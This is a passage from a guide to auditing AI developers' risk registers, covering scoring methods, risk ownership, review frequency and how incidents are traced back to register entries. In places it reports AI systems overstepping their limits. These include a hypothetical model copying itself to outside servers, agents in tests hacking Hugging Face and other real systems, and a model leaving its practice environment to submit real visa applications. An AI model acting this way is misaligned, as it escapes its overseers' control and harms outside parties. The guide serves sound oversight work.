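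The auditor should ask who made each change, when and on what evidence. New test results could justify a lower likelihood, and a lawyer may rightly correct a claim that the company cannot support. But neither explains why the description no longer mentions deaths. If several entries lost their mentions of victims during legal review, and entries that skipped the review kept them, the auditor has direct evidence that legal review removes such details, which would otherwise be conjecture.

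A company may refuse to release drafts that contain legal advice. The auditor can instead ask for the nominations that departments sent in before the lawyers saw them, and should report the refusal if the company withholds those too. Missing drafts do not prove that anyone hid anything, since many companies overwrite old files.

### Objections to the argument

Primary and secondary risk often coincide, so managing one may reduce the other. Power accepts that this is largely true of companies whose main asset is their reputation. David Rowe, a risk specialist sympathetic to Power, gives an example that also supports this objection. In *Is risk management dangerous?*, he describes how companies spent heavily to avoid computer failures at the start of 2000, mainly because no one wanted to be the company that had ignored the warnings. Rowe considers most of this a waste, since organisations that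 did little had no major problems either. That may be too harsh, because those organisations could have benefited from repairs that software suppliers made for everyone. Whether or not the money was wasted, fear of blame led companies to act on a hazard they had never experienced.

Biological weapons and cyberattacks probably stay in AI developers' registers partly because they are so well known that omitting them would be embarrassing. Developers face much less of this pressure to include a hazard that nobody outside the company has heard of, so auditors looking for novel risks should pay most attention to hazards that are neither measured nor well known.

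The two risks also differ when harm exceeds what a company can pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The two risks can also conflict directly. If warnings about AI provoke a political backlash, a company can protect itself by giving fewer warnings, which does not reduce the danger. Power adds that individuals have their own secondary risk. A manager might be safer leaving out an entry that the company needs.

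Another objection, which is largely right, is that defensible records make people accountable. An auditor could not test a hazard search without worksheets, names and reasons for rejected ideas, and Power does not want professionals to escape scrutiny. But records help only if they contain something an outsider can dispute. The sentence "the committee considered all relevant risks" protects the committee but gives the auditor no useful information. Busuioc and Lodge, in another abstract from the CARR series, note that measures intended to increase accountability often have the opposite effect. They attribute this partly to the desire to look competent to particular audiences.

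Auditors also favor findings that are easy to count and defend. They can prove in minutes that nine entries lack a review date, and no one will argue. Showing that a hazard is missing may take weeks, and the company's experts may dispute it. An auditor who wants a report no one will challenge will therefore fill it with findings about missing dates. Reserving time in the audit plan to look for missing hazards makes this less tempting.

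The strongest objection is that a register full of speculation would be useless. David Omand, a former chair of the British government's risk programme, makes this objection in *Improving risk management* (2007), where he recommends dismissing "extremely unrealistic risks". Power argues in *Risky business* that concern for reputation can send organisations on "an endless quest for knowing the unknowable". If the fictional developer's register had 500 speculative entries, its staff would have no time to work on any of them properly.

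A register therefore needs some filter, but it should not depend on whether a hazard has happened before or already has a measure. A better minimum is a plausible path from the company's systems to the harm, with at least one step that somebody can investigate. "AI destroys civilisation" fails this test as it stands. The payment-system scenario passes because engineers can simulate how the agents react to each other. Hazards that fall just short can go on a separate watch list with a named person and a review date. The list should be short enough that this person will read it.

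## Scoring catastrophic entries: likelihood, irreversibility and confidence

A company can list the right hazard in its register and still neglect it because its score is too low. Companies commonly score hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood grade with a severity grade. In the usual five-by-five version, both grades run from 1 to 5. The company multiplies them to get the score and colours the cells from green for low scores to red for high ones. This method is quick, but it tends to rank rare catastrophes too low.

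### Why multiplying grades misleads

Suppose the fictional developer gives a data-centre outage a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 2, and biological misuse a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5. If the developer multiplies the grades, the outage ranks higher, with a score of 8 against 5. The order reverses if the developer instead multiplies the probabilities and amounts of harm that the grades represent.

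| | Data-centre outage | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 4 × 2 | 1 × 5 |
| Score | 8 | 5 |
| Expected events per year | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Loss per event | $1 million | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $500,000 | $100 million |

The expected loss from biological misuse is 200 times as large.

Multiplying the grades fails because they show order but not size. On this scale, going from severity 2 to severity 5 multiplies the loss by 100,000 but the score by only 2.5. A risk with a likelihood of 1 can never score more than 5, however many people it might kill, so it always ranks below one with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, which scores 6. It can also tie with a trivial nuisance that happens all the time (likelihood 5, severity 1).

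*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The fictional register's 60 entries form 1,770 pairs, so at that rate its matrix would correctly compare fewer than 177 of them. One cause is "range compression", Cox's term for giving very different risks the same rating.

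A matrix can even do worse than a random ranking if the likely risks are mostly mild and the severe ones mostly rare. Suppose a simpler grid has only two grades for each factor. Likelihood is high if it exceeds 50% a year, and loss is high if it exceeds $50 million. A risk with one high grade is "medium", and a risk with none is "low".

| Risk | Likelihood per year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss per year |
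|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
| B | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| C | 20% | $55 million | Medium | $11 million |

Risk B has the largest expected loss and the lowest rating. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is common, because many situations mix frequent small problems with rare large ones. A register with 45 operational entries and six catastrophic ones probably has this mix.

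The definitions of the grades also cause problems. An article from the software company Wolters Kluwer contrasts defining "improbable" as "virtually improbable and unrealistic" with defining it as an event that needs a rare combination of factors. Many unprecedented hazards would fit the second definition but not the first.

Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts that matrices have many limitations but still finds them very effective for getting quick results in a workshop. That is a fair defence for operational risks, because the company can check the ranking against outage logs and invoices, but a poor one for catastrophic risks, which have no such records. The company can keep its matrix for the 45 operational entries, but it should not use it to rank the catastrophic ones.

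### Logarithmic scales and the British method

On a logarithmic scale, each grade stands for a fixed multiple of the grade below. The company adds the grades because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities.

If each step is tenfold, likelihood runs from 1 (once in 1,000 years) to 4 (once a year), and severity from 1 ($1 million) to 6 ($100 billion). The outage scores 4 + 1 = 5 and biological misuse scores 1 + 6 = 7. The two-point difference means the expected annual loss from biological misuse is 100 times larger. The true ratio is 200, because the outage's likelihood was rounded up from once every two years to once a year.

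The British government uses logarithmic scales for its National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each likelihood band is about five times the one before. The lowest covers probabilities below 0.2% and the highest those above 25%. Officials grade impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) also gives the bands for deaths:

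| Impact grade | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 9–40 |
| 3 | 41–200 |
| 4 | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | More than 1,000 |

The top band has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people would get the same grade for deaths as the 2019 assessment's hypothetical influenza pandemic, with 820,000 deaths. An AI developer that copied this scale would need to add several grades at the top.

Likelihood grades can also mislead when they cover different time periods. Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over five years, but the chance of a deliberate attack over two. A 5% probability gets the same grade in both cases, although it is about 1% a year over five years and 2.5% a year over two. An AI developer's register mixes accidents and attacks, so an auditor should check that it states the period for every likelihood.

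Each British score describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. This keeps emergency planning proportionate, but the extremes can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose the plausible version of an accident has a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and an extreme version has a 0.01% chance of killing 10 million. The expected deaths are 100 a year from the plausible version and 1,000 from the extreme one. A company that scores only the plausible version should record what it left out.

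### Recording irreversibility

A severity grade measures how bad a harm would be, not whether anyone could undo it. A long data centre outage and the theft of model weights might each cost a company $1 billion. The company can repair the data centre, but it cannot recall every copy of a stolen model. Chin cites a classification of AI harms that treats reversibility and severity as separate dimensions.

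Whether an accident is reversible affects which controls make sense. A company can repair the damage from a reversible accident, learn from it and correct its estimates. It may not get a second attempt after an irreversible one, so it needs to spend more on preventing such accidents than on recovering from them.

For catastrophic entries, the irreversibility field should record the point after which the company could no longer stop the harm from growing. Recording only whether the harm is permanent would be useless, because death is always permanent. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the company can withdraw the chatbot the same day and prevent further deaths. But once a model has copied itself to outside computers, the company can no longer stop it by shutting down its own servers. The entry should also estimate how much time staff would have between the first warning and that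 point.

### Recording confidence

Two entries can have the same likelihood score even if the company based one on ten years of maintenance logs and the other on an afternoon's discussion. The British register therefore gives each likelihood and impact score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors that could change the result. On each risk's own chart, lines extending from the plotted point show the uncertainty.

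The risk researcher Terje Aven similarly proposes reporting a probability together with the "strength of knowledge" behind it. Knowledge is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are scarce, experts disagree or nobody understands the phenomenon well. Most unprecedented AI hazards would meet at least one of these conditions.

Giving an entry less weight because confidence in it is low is usually a mistake. Suppose the company thinks the yearly likelihood of a catastrophe could equally well be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the average is 0.37%, nearly four times as high, because the high value raises the average far more than the low value reduces it. Recording the range in the register keeps this information, which would be lost if only the middle value were recorded.

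### Sending severe entries to the board

A company can also send the board every entry above a certain severity, whatever its likelihood. Entry 57 could then no longer drop off the directors' top-ten list, and the six catastrophic entries would not overload a board meeting.

An internal British method document, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), contains a weaker version of this idea. Officials had to judge from the evidence whether each severe but less likely risk needed its own plan.

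The same document shows how a method can exclude unprecedented hazards. Officials generally left out a risk if its chance of happening in the next year was below 1 in 100,000, and they could set one aside for later review if there was too little evidence to assess it. A limit based on likelihood alone can exclude very large risks. For example, an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000 that would kill all 69 million people in Britain falls below the limit, yet it amounts to 345 expected deaths a year. Probabilities this small are also easy to get wrong. The document converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%.

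Managers can also manipulate a severity rule. If entries graded 5 go to the board, a manager who wants to avoid that can choose 4. Auditors should therefore read the entries just below the threshold most closely.

### One entry scored both ways

To score biological misuse more fully, the fictional developer needs a likelihood. It could start with *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

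The increase is 1.2 percentage points for all models together. If the developer assumes that its own model accounts for a tenth of that, the result is about 0.1% a year. The tenth is a guess, and the developer has to label it as one in the entry.

The company also needs a way to compare deaths with money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage. At that rate, a loss of $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths.

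| Field | Matrix | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 of 5 | 0.1% a year; range 0.01% to 1% |
| Severity | 5 of 5 | $100 billion, or about 45,000 deaths; range $10 billion to $1 trillion |
| Combined | 5 | $100 million a year; range $1 million to $10 billion |
| Irreversibility | No field | Control ends once the pathogen spreads from person to person; the company may have no earlier warning |
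| Confidence | No field | Low: no past case; one expert survey; a guess about this model's share |
| Who sees it | The central risk team | The board, because of the severity |
| What would change it | No field | New results on virology tests; evidence that users can get past the filter |

The top of the combined range is 10,000 times the bottom, but even the bottom, $1 million a year, is twice the expected loss from the outage. The company can therefore be confident about the ranking while knowing very little about the exact figure. If the two ranges had overlapped, the company could not have ranked the entries.

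### A survey of 272 experts

AI developers do not publish the scores in their registers, so an auditor has to compare a register's scores with other sources. The broadest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries answered questions about the 24 subdomains of the MIT database.

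For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five severity grades instead of choosing one. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, from deaths to the loss of democratic norms. The table shows two of these kinds.

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
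| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The panel expects 18 of the 24 risks to each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments add no new AI-specific protections. With practical, cost-effective measures, none of the 24 falls below 5%, and five stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

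The results also show that risks with similar average severity can differ in their chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same mean severity, 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5, but the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. A register with a single severity grade for each risk would probably show the two as equal.

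Combining the 18 results into one total would be wrong. If the outcomes were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the outcomes are probably correlated, and they did not ask about the combined probability.

The percentages are also less reliable than they look. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks without historical precedents. The experts rated only the risks they knew well, which could have made them more worried than other experts. Earlier research has found that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate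 predictions) do.

The severity scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and its thresholds for different kinds of harm do not match, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the biological misuse entry would be "severe" by its 45,000 deaths but "catastrophic" by its $100 billion loss.

A company should not copy these percentages into its register, because they describe the whole world rather than one developer's models. They are more useful for finding odd rankings. The panel gave power centralization an 18% chance of catastrophe, but the fictional register has no entry for it.

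### How far forecasts of catastrophe differ

The Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe much more strictly, as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. In September 2026 it asked four leading AI models for the probability that AI would cause such an event, and took the median. It compares their answers with those of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answered a similar question in May and June. For an older study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about existential catastrophe from AI.

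| Forecasters | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel | Much the same | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Concerned experts in the older study | Existential catastrophe from AI | – | – | 20% |
| Sceptics in the older study | Existential catastrophe from AI | – | – | 0.12% |

The two groups' estimates in the older study differ by a factor of more than 160. The institute says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%.

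Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasts comes from how they define a catastrophe. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities by 2030 is about 46 times the AI models' 0.47% for the same period. But the panel's figure counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, whereas the AI models' figure requires about 800 million deaths, so two people with identical expectations could give both answers. A register entry that cites a forecast should therefore state which event the forecast is about.

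The AI models' estimates also differ, ranging for 2050 from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so a developer that used only one model could get a figure five times larger or smaller depending on which it chose. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, which is a good reason to take these systems' forecasts seriously. But the benchmark can only score questions whose outcomes are known, so a good score is indirect evidence of skill at forecasting events that have never happened.

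Asking a single human expert is no safer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A company that records only one expert's best guess leaves out both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

### Whether to use numbers at all

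Some risk managers object that giving a probability for an unprecedented event is false precision. These forecasts vary widely and are hard to check, which supports the objection. Directors who never see the guess behind a number such as 0.1% may also mistake it for a measurement.

The British government partly shares this view. It lists the effects of AI among its "chronic" risks, which build up over time. It considers ordinary estimates of probability and impact less effective for these risks, so it assesses them with scenarios and systems analysis instead. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) says that a separate government register of AI risks includes loss of control.

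The opposing argument is that a company makes a judgement about likelihood even if it never writes one down. Suppose the fictional developer could halve the risk of a $100 billion biological disaster by spending $20 million a year on a better filter. If it gives full weight to harm to other people, the filter is worth buying when the yearly probability is above 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500:

0.5 × 0.0004 × $100 billion = $20 million

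A company that turns down the filter acts as if the probability were lower than that. It might have a good reason, but without a stated probability, nobody can ask for the reason or notice when it stops being true.

This side has the better argument, provided the company uses ranges. To decide on the filter, the company only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 in 2,500. Its range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and most of that is above the threshold, which supports buying the filter. Refusing to give a number would not have removed the uncertainty, and the matrix score of 5 is based on the same guess but is less useful.

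Severity is often easier to estimate than likelihood. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. A developer could estimate how many people a described attack would harm without knowing how likely the attack was.

The sceptics are right about slow, diffuse harms such as the loss of human agency, where it is hard to say what single event a yearly probability would refer to. A written scenario with warning signs is more useful for such harms than an invented percentage, but the entry still needs a severity grade so that the rule about the board applies.

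### Testing a score

An auditor should first find out who set the score. In the British system, the department that owns a risk scores it, and outside experts challenge the result. An AI developer can work the same way if the challenge is genuine. For example, if the vice-president for deployment scores the likelihood of misuse and is also responsible for launching products on time, someone without that conflict should review the score.

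The auditor can then ask for the evidence and try to reproduce the score. The working papers should give the scenario, the time period, the source of each number and the assumptions that matter most. For biological misuse, the auditor would focus on the assumption that this model accounts for a tenth of the added risk. If half is equally defensible, the likelihood could be 0.6% a year instead of 0.1%.

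The auditor can also have two qualified people score a few entries without seeing the company's grades or each other's. Cox found that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, so some disagreement is normal. If the two scorers' likelihood estimates differ by a factor of 50 and the register shows a single figure, the auditor should ask the company to replace it with a range.

An auditor can also check whether a score has ever changed. The British government raised its impact grade for a failure of the water supply from the lowest in its 2025 register to the highest in 2026. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services. The change shows how wrong a grade can be, but also that someone was still checking it. If the fictional developer has kept biological misuse at 1 since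 early 2025 while releasing four more capable models, the auditor should ask why. Better safeguards may have offset the added capability, but then the company should be able to show both changes.

Finally, the auditor should ask the risk owner what the company would do differently if the likelihood were ten times higher. The owner should be able to name a decision, such as delaying a release, buying a better filter or limiting access to the model. If the company would do the same thing at any likelihood, it is not using the score, and making the score more accurate would not help.

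## Checking owners, review dates and change history

A register entry with a careful description and a defensible score is useful only if someone acts on it and keeps it up to date. BP's engineers had a register at Macondo, but nobody seems to have used it in the months before the blowout. An auditor can check for this kind of neglect fairly easily, with a few interviews and some saved copies of the register.

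### What makes an owner real

The owner field should name a person rather than a department, so that the auditor has someone to interview. That person must be able to act on the risk.

In the fictional register, the vice-president for deployment owns entry 57, on cyber offence. The auditor could ask what the vice-president would do if the filter failed tomorrow. An owner with authority over the filter could take the model offline and explain afterwards, instead of having to ask someone else to act. The entry also includes a commitment to bring in outside testers by March 2027, so the auditor should check that a budget the vice-president controls includes money for them. The vice-president also needs a way to reach the directors when the chief executive disagrees, and the best evidence that one exists is a past occasion when someone used it.

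Published documents rarely settle these points. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI makes one company in its group responsible for complying with California's law and another for complying with the EU's code. This shows which company answers to a regulator, but not which person would notice a failing control. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Because the group's members only advise, a register that named one of them as the owner of a catastrophic risk would probably name the wrong person.

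The vice-president's duty to launch products on time is a reason to have someone else review the scores, but not to change the owner, because a reviewer can correct a biased judgement. An owner in the safety team would have less of a conflict but probably less power, and so might be unable to act even on a correct judgement.

### Risks that cross departments

Loss of control is harder to assign to an owner than cyber offence. At the fictional developer, the research department trains the models, the infrastructure team decides which systems they can reach, the monitoring team watches what they do, the operations team can shut them down, and the deployment department decides who may use them. Anyone the risk team nominates as owner can truthfully say that other departments run most of the controls. The entry may then have no owner, or the risk team may name all five department heads, each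 of whom can assume that another is dealing with it.

In both cases, no one attends to the gaps between departments. For example, the monitoring team might follow its procedure and raise an alarm at three in the morning, while the operations team follows its own and waits for the research department to confirm the alarm before shutting anything down.

A register can avoid this by naming one owner for the whole scenario and a separate person for each control, with a written rule about who decides when they disagree. The owner has to be able to give orders to all five departments, so the only candidates may be the chief executive or a close deputy. Because they have little time, the entry should also name someone who works on the risk every week and can reach the owner at any hour.

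### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Ownership can also become unclear after a reorganisation. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a single head of preparedness to lead the Preparedness Framework, develop threat models, run capability evaluations and set risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By August 2026 the Financial Times and OpenAI were giving different accounts of what had happened to the preparedness team.

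OpenAI had already changed its safety management in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, an executive in charge of both was to replace him.

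The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. On 18 August, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety".

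Engadget apologised for its earlier version of the story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Constantin added OpenAI's denial but kept the original article, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different subjects. Constantin concluded that no single team had the whole picture any more, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it. An auditor doesn't need to decide whether OpenAI disbanded the team, because a team can keep its name after losing its duties, and the duties can outlast the team. It is more useful to ask who now does each part of the old job:

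- Who sets the risk thresholds, which the job listing assigned to the head of preparedness?
- Who owns the risks outside the three subjects? OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 also covers harmful manipulation, and its definition of loss of control includes deception as well as self-improvement.
- Who looks for risks that nobody has listed? In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns".
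- Who has taken over the formal powers of the head of preparedness? The May framework names the holder of this post among those who may propose changes to it.
- Can the head of safety reach the board without going through an executive who also runs research?

OpenAI may have good answers to all five that a spokesperson's short statement to journalists left out. The merger could strengthen ownership, because an executive in charge of both research and safety may be able to stop a training run that a separate head of safety could only object to. But that executive also has to deliver the research, which may make them less willing to stop a run.

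### Review by calendar and by trigger

A company can review an entry on fixed dates or after relevant events, such as a new model, a crossed capability threshold or a reorganisation. Fixed dates are easy to plan and don't depend on anyone noticing a change. Reviews after events happen when entries are most likely to be wrong.

The annual review, a common standard in other industries, is too slow for catastrophic entries at an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an older estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A more recent count comes from Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, which lists 23 flagship releases from seven developers in the first half of 2026. This works out at one release per developer about every 55 days:

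181 days × 7 developers / 23 releases ≈ 55 days

At that pace, a developer releases six or seven flagship models between two annual reviews. On average, a model's review comes six months after its release, by which time the developer has released about three more. Even with quarterly reviews, a developer would release one or two models between reviews. The pace is an average over developers with very different schedules, and it depends on which releases count as flagships, so an auditor should use the company's own release dates.

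The models also change substantially in that time. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, from that month, and its o3, from April 2025, differed by only about 10 points.

Misuse can change just as fast. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattackers who used its model as still "very much in the loop". By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A register entry that assumed close human direction would have been out of date within three months.

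Gomez and colleagues compare four frequencies for internal audits done by an independent team. An entry's owner carries out its ordinary review, but a company has similar options for how often to do each.

| Option | Strengths and costs according to Gomez and colleagues | Possible use for a risk register |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Predictable and sustainable; findings can go out of date between audits | Operational entries that change slowly |
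| Every three or six months | More current; takes a lot of staff time and is uncommon in other industries | Catastrophic entries |
| Ad hoc | Gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks; disrupts other work | After a serious incident or a reorganisation |
| Continuous | Finds problems almost immediately; needs investment and technical skill | An automatic warning when an entry is older than the newest model |

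An ad hoc audit takes 42 to 56 days, about as long as the average gap between model releases. If a developer starts the audit only after a release, its next model could be ready by the time the auditors report. The owner's review therefore has to happen before the release, and ideally before staff start using the model internally.

OpenAI's recent documents include some earlier triggers. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that this was happening with cyber capabilities. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns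 from rewards.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* combines both approaches. OpenAI assesses the framework at least once a year and decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. At one release every 55 days, a random date is more likely than not to fall in the month before a release. The exception avoids duplicate work, but customers may keep using the older model long after its successor appears.

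OpenAI can also reassess the framework in response to changes in the law, model capabilities or industry practice, but its list of examples doesn't include reorganisations. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits well suited to governance because decision-making structures change infrequently, but OpenAI's recent history is a counterexample. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that the company disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported changes among its top executives in April. The safety changes followed in July. A register that listed owners correctly in January could have been wrong about several of them by August.

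Triggers can't fully replace fixed review dates. A capability threshold works only for a capability that someone already measures, so an unprecedented hazard may never set one off. For catastrophic entries, a sensible minimum seems to be a quarterly review, plus extra reviews when a new model is introduced, a threshold is crossed or the organisation restructures.

### Four tests of the fictional register

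The auditor should interview owners without the register in front of them, and preferably before they know which entries will be discussed, because an owner who has just read an entry can repeat it. The auditor asks which risks the owner answers for, how the worst one could happen, what controls exist and what the owner last decided about it. Owners don't need to remember exact scores, but it is a serious problem if they don't know they own a risk.

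The vice-president for deployment describes entry 57 accurately and recalls delaying a release over it. The register assigns automated AI research to the research department's chief of staff, who prepares reports but can't slow a project down. It assigns loss of control to the head of alignment research, who says the operations team decides when to shut a model down, but the head of operations says the research department decides. Two of the six catastrophic entries therefore name an owner who lacks authority, which an auditor could not have learned from the owner field alone.

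The auditor should also ask how much time each owner spent on the last review. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He argued that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. This is one former employee's account, but a company could fill in every owner field and still leave owners too little time for a careful review.

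Next, the auditor sorts the entries by the date their text last changed. Old text is harmless in an entry about an office lease, but among the catastrophic entries, the auditor looks for any last changed before both of the company's latest release approvals, on 20 May and 9 September 2026.

To confirm the result, the auditor compares three saved copies of the register, one from before the May approval, one from the summer and one from after September. Software can highlight every difference in seconds. In three of the six catastrophic entries, only the review date changed.

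| Entry | Owner has authority | Change to the text through two releases | Latest review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Yes | None | 21 September |
| Chemical misuse | Yes | New test results | 21 September |
| Cyber offence | Yes | New indicator values and action plan | 21 September |
| Automated AI research | No | None | 16 March |
| Loss of control | No | None | 21 September |
| Theft of model weights | Yes | New access rules | 21 September |

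The last test is to **look for review dates that change while the text does not**. A report of overdue reviews would flag only the entry on automated AI research. The entries on biological misuse and loss of control look current because someone moved their review dates forward in June and again in September. The version history shows that one account updated the dates of 41 entries in six minutes on 21 September, or about nine seconds per entry.

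This could be innocent if a clerk was recording the results of a long meeting. The auditor asks for the minutes and finds that the meeting lasted one hour and had all 41 entries on the agenda. That left less than 90 seconds for each entry, which is too little time to review loss of control, though it is enough for the office lease.

An unchanged entry can still be correct. An owner who has checked it against a new model should add a sentence explaining what they checked and why nothing needed to change. New wording doesn't prove that a review took place either, so the auditor has to compare the text with the facts. According to the entry on loss of control, the company's models still cannot alter its code. This was true in March, but the model approved in May has been altering the code ever since.

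## Tracing incidents, near misses and test results into the register

Between two reviews of an entry, a company may collect evidence that the entry is wrong. This evidence is often in test logs, security alerts and messages from worried staff, where the risk owner may never see it. An auditor can gather it, trace each item to the register, and check whether the entry, its score or its controls changed. This form of the tracing test covers whether the company updates its entries as well as whether they exist.

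### Choosing the events

The auditor needs incident logs, evaluation reports, findings from outside the company and reports from staff. The logs should include ordinary technical faults, because staff may not have recognised a fault as a safety problem. They should also cover training and testing. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

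Outside findings include accidents at competitors. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. These incidents gave any other developer that tests agents a reason to review its own risk register entries that summer.

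An event calls for a review if it contradicts something in the register, for example because a control failed, a model did something the entry assumes it can't do, or harm could have happened in a way the scenario leaves out. Most records don't meet this test. Requiring that someone was hurt would be a poor test, since it would exclude every near miss. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, offers a better definition for AI agents. It counts an event as a control incident if agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

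An episode at Anthropic would probably meet this definition. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them. The harm was negligible, but a register entry based on the assumption that models stay inside their practice environment would have needed correcting.

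Whoever selects the events should not know which register entries changed and, to limit hindsight bias, should use only what staff knew at the time. As with the crosswalk, it helps if two people select events independently.

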